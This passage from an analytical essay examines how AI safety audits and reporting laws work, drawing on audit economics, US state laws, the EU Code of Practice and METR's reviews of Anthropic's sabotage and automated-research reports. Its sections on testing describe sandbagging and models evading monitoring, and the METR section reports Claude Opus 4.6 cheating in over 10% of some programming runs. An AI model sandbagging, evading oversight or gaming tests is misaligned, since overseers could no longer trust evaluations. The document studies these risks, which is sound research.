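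*Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* found that the extra demand went mostly to the cheaper end of the market. Among audited companies, those just above the limits where audits become mandatory were much less likely to use one of the four largest accounting firms than those just below, which had chosen to have an audit. When a country extended the duty to another 10% of its companies, the number of audit firms grew by 7%. Smaller audit firms and less experienced auditors served the new clients, and the average wage of auditors fell. Breuer and colleagues found no significant benefits in productivity, tax collection or well-being for the companies or anyone who deals with them.

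The size of an audit firm is only a rough measure of quality, and a small company with simple accounts may not need a famous auditor. But a company that wants an audit only to satisfy the law has every reason to buy the cheapest one that qualifies. Lenders who know this won't put much weight on the result, so the company pays a fee and gets little in return. An AI developer's payoff may therefore be lowest when the law requires an audit but sets no standard for what it must involve. A developer that would have paid for a demanding audit can still do so, but it has to persuade the regulator that its certificate means more than other developers' certificates.

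Low-quality safety audits would require low-quality auditors, and the market for testing the most advanced AI models may still be too small to support many of them. In the European data, however, new audit firms appeared after the law created demand for audits.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports.

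*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered this system unreliable. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably hadn't taken them. The regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality. Industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on the audits.

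The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They included all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to private audits, and randomly chose half the plants in each region for the new rules:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
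- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones might have raised suspicion. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors had been understating pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new rules reduced that understatement by 50% to 70%.

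Selection can't easily explain this result, because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules and some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Those auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules than at the others.

The plants also cut their actual emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closure, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

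Working out how this affected the plants' payoffs takes some inference. A plant under the new rules didn't pay the auditor, whereas plants under the old rules that reported a payment spent about 24,000 rupees on average. But a dirty plant could no longer buy a false report, so it had to spend money on reducing pollution or risk a penalty. The value of an honest system to a clean plant depends on how the regulator treated reports under the old rules.

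Suppose 60% of plants actually comply (a figure invented for this example) and auditors always pass them. If the share of all plants that get a false pass drops from 29% to 6%, a pass is correct 67% of the time under the old rules and 91% under the new ones.

| How sure the regulator must be before it approves | Plants approved, old rules | Plants approved, new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 66% |
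| 75% | 0% | 66% |

When auditors become honest, a regulator that was already willing to accept a doubtful pass approves fewer plants. A regulator that no longer believed audits can start approving plants again, which benefits the clean ones. Gujarat before the experiment doesn't match either case exactly, because the regulator could ignore the audits without closing every plant. Plants that escaped attention this way were in a similar position to those in the first case.

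The experiment tested the four changes together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. Stahl and Strausz's case for letting the seller pay assumed an honest auditor, but in Gujarat, auditors that depended on the plants for business were often dishonest, even though they could lose their licence for it.

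Central payment would be easy to copy for AI, and in some ways easier with a handful of rich developers than with hundreds of factories. Random assignment works only if several auditors are qualified. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An agency can return to a chimney and take the same reading, and rechecking a 20% sample across hundreds of plants gives it a good idea of which auditors are accurate. A second team could rerun tests of what an AI model can do, but with so few models it would take years to build a comparable record. Nobody could check a claim that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million by waiting to see whether one happens. An auditor's pay could therefore depend on the accuracy of its test results, but hardly on whether it is right about the risk itself.

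### Grades in the window

Whereas the audits in Gujarat informed a regulator, Los Angeles County wanted restaurant inspections to inform customers. After a television report in November 1997 used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens, the county required restaurants to display a card with their hygiene grade, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, and the new rule let customers see the results.

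Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, sales tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the introduction of hygiene grade cards. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. That gain doesn't show that restaurants as a group earned more, since some of an A restaurant's extra customers may have come from its neighbours.

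Jin and Leslie could also compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure, because each city in the county decided whether to adopt the rule and some took months to do so. Until then, restaurants in those cities received a card after an inspection but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found only small differences between the effects of compulsory and voluntary display on hygiene scores. This fits the theory of unraveling, but most of these cities were about to make display compulsory, and restaurants may have been preparing for that.

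Higher scores might have meant cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie argued that kitchens had become cleaner, because hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. But when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) added more data on hospital admissions and reported illnesses and improved the method in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, the effect disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall anyway. Without evidence that the grades reduced illness, it is much harder to rule out that inspectors became more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers.

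A safety grade for AI models could have the same problem. If a bad grade hurts the developer, the developer has a reason to improve the model, but also a reason to pressure the grader. Either could raise grades, so a rise alone wouldn't show that models had become safer. In Los Angeles, researchers could compare the grades with thousands of cases of food poisoning. For catastrophic risks, such data wouldn't exist or would come too late.

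When proof is free and disclosure voluntary, restaurants disclose much less than the theory of unraveling predicts. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grades in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade appearing online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose them. Among restaurants with an A, however, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were "countersignaling", or showing confidence by choosing not to prove their quality.

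Silence from a well-known AI developer could be ambiguous for the same reason, and a regulator that always read it as bad news would sometimes be wrong. A mandate would stop the developer from countersignaling. If its results were good, the developer would probably lose little beyond the cost of the paperwork.

Customers may also care less about an AI model's safety grade than about a restaurant's hygiene grade. A diner who ignores a C grade risks getting ill, but a business that buys access to an AI model bears only a tiny part of the risk that the model helps someone kill thousands of people. The business therefore has little reason to pay more for a safer model. A grade for reliability, or for how well a model protects customers' data, should affect a developer's sales more than a grade for catastrophic risk.

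### Industries where accidents are rare and severe

The best measurements of payoffs come from studies of small companies, factories and restaurants, where there are many firms and most failures are modest. Aviation and nuclear power look more like advanced AI, but studies of them provide a different kind of evidence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medical software, corporate accounting and telecommunications. It describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure how well the auditing works.

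Stein and colleagues find that public bodies do more of the auditing where the risks are severe or poorly understood, where checking is expensive and uses sensitive information, and where a few firms dominate the market. Private auditors do more of it where there are too many firms or products for the government to check. Thousands of companies publish annual accounts, for example, and the damage from one bad set is limited. Stein and colleagues also see a trade-off between independence and efficiency. A public auditor doesn't depend on the firm for its next contract, but it is usually slower to hire and to adapt to new demands.

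For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for the most critical risks, especially when the tests need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's management and security, and run standard benchmark tests. This would use public auditors where a false pass is most dangerous, and it would be feasible because there are so few frontier developers.

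*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), an earlier draft with fuller appendices, estimates how many people US public bodies employ for this work. It then scales those numbers to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year, its figure for US generative AI in 2024.

| What the public body oversees | Staff | Staff if scaled to the AI industry | Share in technical jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
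| Aircraft safety | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Corporate accounting | fewer than 30 | fewer than 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors for AI. The estimate is very rough, because the scaled figures for the three riskiest industries differ by a factor of up to 20. They also admit that an industry's revenue doesn't necessarily show how many audits it needs.

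A developer that the regulator doesn't trust may find a pass from an independent public body worth waiting for. For a developer that the regulator already trusts, the audit only delays approval, and in a fast-moving market a delay of a few months could easily cost more than any audit fee. If the public body is understaffed, the delay would be longer but its passes would be no more convincing.

According to Stein and colleagues, public bodies in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity learned from years of access to firms' information and wrote more standardised rules, which over time allowed private auditors to take over some of the auditing. The first AI developers to go through such a system would bear much of the cost of teaching the auditors, while later ones would benefit from clearer rules and quicker checks.

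## What an audit of an AI safety case can verify, and what the law requires

Even an experienced, independent auditor can only certify claims that evidence can settle. The auditors in Gujarat had to measure chimney emissions. Some claims in an AI safety case can also be measured, but the main one is usually that the model can't do something dangerous, which can't be measured directly.

### Taking a safety case apart

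A test score is the easiest part of a safety case to verify. The auditor can rerun the test and check that the model is the same one customers will use.

Proving that the list of tests is complete is much harder. A developer can show that it ran 50 tests, but the reports on those 50 don't show whether it ran another with a worse result. To check this, an auditor would need records that the developer can't edit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest using records of computing power to look for undisclosed training runs. A test usually takes far less computing power than training a model, so an undisclosed test would be harder to find this way.

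A developer can also prove that it put at least a certain amount of effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. It can show how many attempts it made, which tools it gave the model, and whether it retrained a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. But it can't easily prove that it did no further testing. If it tested for another month and found something alarming, it could hand over only the earlier records.

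An auditor can inspect a developer's security practices by checking who has access to the model's files or by trying to break in. The auditor then learns how well the safeguards worked during the audit, but not whether staff bypass them at other times or whether someone has already stolen a copy undetected.

The last thing to check is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion, which a reviewer can judge if they see the whole argument. But sound reasoning doesn't prove that the evidence is complete, because a developer that left out its worst results can make the same argument as one that had no bad results.

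| Part of the safety case | Provable, hidden or argued? | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | Provable | The model gets this score | Whether it did worse on other tests |
| List of tests | Omissions can stay hidden | Each listed test took place | Whether the list is complete |
| Elicitation effort | Provable as a minimum | The developer tried at least this hard | Whether it tried harder and found something |
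| Security practice | Provable at the time of the visit | The safeguards worked that day | Whether they work all year |
| No dangerous capability | Only argued | These methods found none | Whether there is one |
| Reasoning | Only argued | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the evidence is complete |

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have used safety cases. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They also object to calling a system safe because its developer couldn't find a problem just before release. Aircraft engineers base their safety case on decisions made throughout the design process, with test flights as only one part of it.

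Given this criticism, a developer might make its safety case easier to verify by including claims about its training data. It can't prove that its model knows nothing about making a biological weapon, but it may be able to prove that it removed certain material from the data, because the removal leaves records. The model could still have the knowledge if the filter missed something or the model worked out the rest, but the records give an auditor more to check than a failed attempt to get a dangerous answer.

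### Looking for a danger and not finding it

The developer of the safest model cannot prove its claim by direct inspection, as Grossman's apple seller can by opening the box. Its evidence is that its tests found no problems, and a developer whose tests did find problems can give the same impression by leaving those tests out. A sceptical regulator may then refuse both developers, as the FAA did in Jiang's example.

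Even if nobody hides anything, the reliability of a clean result depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose one in five models has a certain dangerous capability, and a test finds it with probability *d* when it is there. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability is 0.2(1 − *d*) / [0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8].

| Chance that the test finds the capability if it exists | Chance that the model has it after a clean result |
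|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 99.6% | 0.1% |

An auditor can confirm that the test took place and found nothing. The number in the left column is an estimate, and the developer may not know it any better than the regulator. The developer could roughly estimate it by giving a copy of the model a dangerous ability and counting how often its testers find it, but a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

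The evidence game still applies when the developer doesn't know how safe its AI model is, because the developer's type is the evidence it holds. Under full verifiability, the developer could prove exactly how it searched and what it found. The regulator would then know as much as the developer, but both could be wrong about the model's safety. A duty to test can help only if the required test is better than the one the developer would have chosen.

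OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects this uncertainty. The company treats the abilities it finds in a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also classified some models as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule it out. In those cases the company was as sceptical of its own clean results as a regulator in the theoretical models would be.

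### A model that recognises the test

The evidence game assumes that nobody can forge evidence. This assumption fails, even if the developer is honest, when a model detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose the test finds 80% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it as a test, but only 20% of those that do. If half of dangerous models recognise it, the test finds 50% of them overall. A clean result then leaves an 11% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 4.8%. A regulator that approves models once it is 90% sure they are safe would approve this one at 4.8% but not at 11%. The developer therefore loses its approval because the regulator suspects that the model may recognise the test, and the developer can't remove that suspicion by opening its own records.

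The problem gets worse as models improve. On OpenAI's scale for the risk of losing control of a model, one at the lowest tier may underperform on a test if someone tells it to. At the highest tier, a model is so good at avoiding detection that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control. A clean result would be very weak evidence that such a model is safe, however carefully an auditor checked the result.

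Auditors have a better chance if they can see more than the model's answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three depths of access:

- With black-box access, evaluators can only ask questions and read the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
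- With white-box access, they can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it.

A model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it is unable to do a task or is refusing or holding back. Retraining the model can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators mostly get black-box access and have days rather than weeks to test a model. Two organisations had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short, shallow test is more likely to miss a danger, so passing one should do less to persuade a sceptical regulator.

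The developer has its own reasons to limit access. Evaluators could use the model's next-word probabilities to work out its size, and those who work for several companies might accidentally pass one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, could address most of these risks.

### Four levels of assurance

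Testing a model is only one part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how sure an auditor can be about a company's safety claims and what the auditor needs to see.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of a model through black-box access, and the company's own statements | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
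| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, any decision or process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Training data, hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

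After three weeks, an auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This finding gives some information about the model, but the auditor takes most of the company's statements about itself on trust. Those statements are close to cheap talk unless the law punishes false ones.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares its written policies with records of real decisions. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch companies that report only their favourable results. It should also catch careless companies, but not one determined to deceive. An auditor at AAL-3 could examine anything it liked, which comes close to having the complete test log that raised the developer's payoff in some earlier examples. Only AAL-4 is meant to work against a company that forges evidence, so the basic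 rule of the evidence game, that evidence cannot be forged, is the hardest to guarantee in practice.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and stand to gain if audits become common. Still, even a $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, though a delayed release or a leaked secret could cost far more.

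### Reporting laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws for large AI developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first and has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the version the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

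All three laws require a developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved. None of the laws requires it to use outside evaluators or run a specific test.

The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This ban roughly matches the evidence game's rule against forgery, but how closely will depend largely on when an omission counts as misleading.

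Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Unlike silence in the models, a redaction shows readers that the developer has withheld information. Readers still can't tell whether it is a bad result or a valuable secret, as in the earlier example with random disclosure costs.

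By default, each state also collects summaries every three months of the risks from models that companies use internally, and it exempts these summaries from public records laws. This arrangement resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model, which informed the authorities without alerting a rival.

New York's law goes a little further than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail". It also lets a state office consider further reporting requirements, so the duties could grow without a new law.

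### A developer's own rules

These laws don't prescribe tests, but they require a developer to comply with the framework it has published. If a developer promises a test in its framework, it is legally required to run that test. This gives developers something like the power to commit to a public testing plan, which in theory gives them their highest expected payoff.

The commitment is weak, though. A developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it. A developer can also promise very little in its framework. The laws require it to summarize only the assessments it carries out under that framework, so a developer that fears bad results has a reason to write a narrow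 one, just as a reporting duty discouraged testing in the earlier models.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that Illinois is the first state to require this. California and New York don't require any outside check.

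The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's framework and reporting rules, which includes following its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. The Act doesn't require the auditor to decide whether any model is safe. A company with strict danger thresholds could fail for missing a step even though one with lax thresholds could pass. The auditor can see any materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted reports, but the Act doesn't mention running tests on the models. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes.

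Passing the audit would therefore make a developer's promises more believable without showing that they were good. This could help a developer with a demanding framework, because the regulator and customers would have more reason to believe that the developer follows it. A developer with a vague framework would get a certificate that means little, but readers who don't compare the frameworks would see no difference between the two certificates.

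The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules are stricter than leaving everything to the contract, but they don't include the random assignment, central payment and repeat checks tested in Gujarat. An auditor that wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so it can't withhold a bad report altogether, as some developers in the earlier models could. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy, so the Illinois regulator may see less than the auditor did. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial that leads a company to fix its procedures is harmless, unlike repeating a safety test until an unsafe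 model happens to pass.

Illinois will also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own, but only if that law requires independent audits too.

### Testing duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The details are in the 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

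A company that signs the Code must use tests that are at least state of the art. It must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model would, and take steps against sandbagging. When it decides whether the risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for abilities its tests may have missed. The Code sets a minimum standard for the tests but lets the company choose them.

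Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report with all the test results relevant to understanding the risks. This is much closer to the mandatory disclosure in the economic models than a summary is. The company must also describe how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of the AI model's inputs and outputs from each test.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like, but not to find rare failures. If 10% of a model's answers were dangerous, five random samples would include none of them 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 44 samples would cut that chance to about 1%. The company draws the samples itself, so the office also has to trust that they are random.

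Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and evaluators may need access to things such as internal data and model versions with fewer safeguards. The Code doesn't specify exactly how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access might suit a model that is far more capable than earlier ones, or a release that depends on the results.

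A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the model is about as safe as an earlier one that the company has already assessed or that was on the market before the Code. A developer with an accepted model can therefore avoid some of the scrutiny that a more novel model would face.

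### A company's promise of outside review

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 2026, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It aims to have outside experts review these reports, but has to do so only if a model can automate AI research to a degree that the policy defines and the public report also leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review at other times.

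Anthropic itself decides whether each condition holds. It can avoid a compulsory review by publishing more, so it must inform either the public or a reviewer.

The reviewer receives the report with only the redactions that the law requires and has 30 days to comment publicly. It assesses the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions, and may criticise Anthropic as long as it doesn't reveal confidential information. It can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

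This review assesses whether the safety case's argument is sound, which the Illinois audit largely leaves out. But the policy gives the reviewer only the report and answers to some questions, and doesn't guarantee access to the models. The reviewer could point out that a test was too weak, but might not discover that the company had left one out. Much like the Illinois audit, a separate yearly review by a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

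Anthropic can rewrite these promises. Version 3.4 was the fifth version of the policy in less than five months. The company addresses legal requirements such as California's in separate documents, so breaching the policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

| Rule | Reporting | Testing | Outside access | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Summaries of assessments and results | Only what the developer's framework promises | None required | Mandatory disclosure without mandatory testing |
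| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same | None required | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar to California, plus a redacted audit report | The same | A yearly auditor sees the company's records | A public plan that an auditor checks |
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | All relevant results, with random samples | State-of-the-art tests, which the developer chooses | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Mandatory testing and mandatory disclosure |
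| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, voluntary | A risk report every three to six months | Tests that the company chooses | A reviewer sees the private report in some cases | Voluntary disclosure with a confidential reviewer |

None of these rules requires a developer to prove that its model is safe. Illinois comes closest to requiring proof, but only proof that the developer followed its own rules. A developer also does not need a regulator's approval before releasing a model. In the three states, it can publish its report on the day of release, and under the EU Code it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

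In the models' terms, the developer therefore starts out like one the regulator already trusts. It can release its model without persuading anyone in government, so evidence that reaches the regulator is more likely to hurt it than help it. Customers who haven't decided whether to buy may still reward proof. In Europe, the developer also has more use for claims it can prove, because it could lose its place on the market. The Commission has been able to demand access to models and order recalls since August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

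## Outside reviews of developers' safety reports

Most of the new laws don't require anyone outside an AI developer to judge whether its safety argument is sound. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments three times. The first review was a pilot in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR, 2025). In each of two more reviews, published in 2026, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it.

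### The March review

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The report made four main claims:

- Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals of its own.
- Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
- The model's limited abilities make it very hard for it to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

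According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR could read the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Anthropic gave intellectual property as the reason for four of the cuts and public safety for the fifth. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could release part of one with little harm. This kind of review benefits a developer with secrets, because a reviewer who has read a redacted passage can tell the public whether it hides a bad result or a valuable secret without revealing the secret.

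METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It agreed with two of the four claims, mostly agreed with the one about training, and was uncertain about the claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them as tests, or how its behaviour changed when it did. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. In METR's own testing, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

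METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, and Anthropic had tried to do so mostly by asking 16 members of staff.

METR also doubted Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. After learning privately how the scale and training had changed, METR thought the differences were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer much reassurance. This disagreement suggests that the EU Code's exemption for models about as safe as an earlier one will be hard to apply.

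Anthropic privately told METR that a worrying experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable at the task than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic saw a draft of the review on 25 February and sent METR a revised report on 3 March, which METR also reviewed. METR dropped two of its eight significant issues and six of its 15 minor ones, and now fully agreed with the claim about training. Its main objections and overall verdict stayed the same. Anthropic could fix many of the other problems by explaining its reasoning better, but the main ones required new tests. METR (2026) advises readers to start with its review of the February version, so the original faults remain on record.

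### The May review

The second review covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. Because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, this argument again depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

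This time METR also received the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations and some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.

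If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box. A sceptical reader should assume that "below 50%" means just under 50%, as Grossman's buyer assumes that "at least six apples" means exactly six. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. A finer scale would let a developer with a weaker model prove more.

At first, three of the 16 employees thought the replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could push the results towards low risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. The survey's title and wording might also have encouraged reassuring answers.

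Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 employees below 50% and one missing answer. METR's March review had repeated the claim that all five had changed their minds, and the mistake came out only in a second review with access to more of the details.

METR also saw a gap in the logic, because a model that couldn't replace researchers might still do enough of their work to speed up AI progress dramatically. And Anthropic hadn't explained why AI research would be the first dangerous field that models could automate.

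METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

| | March review | May review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Risk from automated research is very low |
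| METR's view of the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees |
| METR's view of the case for it | Several subclaims are weak | Inadequate |
| Significant issues, original report | 8 | 5 |
| Significant issues, after revisions | 6 | 4 |
| Role of outside evidence | Raised METR's confidence | Necessary for METR to agree |

(The last count for May assumes two changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. One was to report the missing answer, and the other was to add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question.)

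### What the verdicts did for Anthropic's standing

Opus 4.6 was already on the market, so neither review could affect whether it was approved, but both could change how much people believed Anthropic. People who gave the company's own assurances little weight had a new reason to accept the conclusions, since a critic with access to unpublished material agreed with them. The reviews also gave anyone who had taken the reports at face value reason to trust the next one less, especially after May. As in the models, a developer that people already trusted had more to lose.

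The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to veto both reviews, but it let them appear. The veto was probably of little use to Anthropic, because it had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. If no review had appeared, readers would have known that something was missing, whereas the regulator in Dye's model would not. METR could also indicate any redactions to its own text. It reported rewording one minor point in March and making no redactions in May. METR wants to remove the general veto from future agreements.

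METR's verdicts were more favorable than the reports alone would have justified because it also used outside evidence. A regulator deciding before release wouldn't have that evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that the report leaves a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that if it does, there is a 70% chance someone will notice within three months of public use. If nobody has noticed the ability after three months, the chance that the model has it falls to 3.2%. That would satisfy a regulator that has to be 95% sure the model lacks the ability, but the regulator would have blocked the release that produced the evidence. Reviewers would also lack this evidence for a model that only the company's own staff use, since it has no public record.

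Outside evidence may also weaken a developer's incentive to write a good report, because the developer gains less from filling gaps that the reviewer will fill anyway. METR's published criticism restores some of that incentive, but only if readers read more than the overall verdict.

### Later reviews, and a report without one

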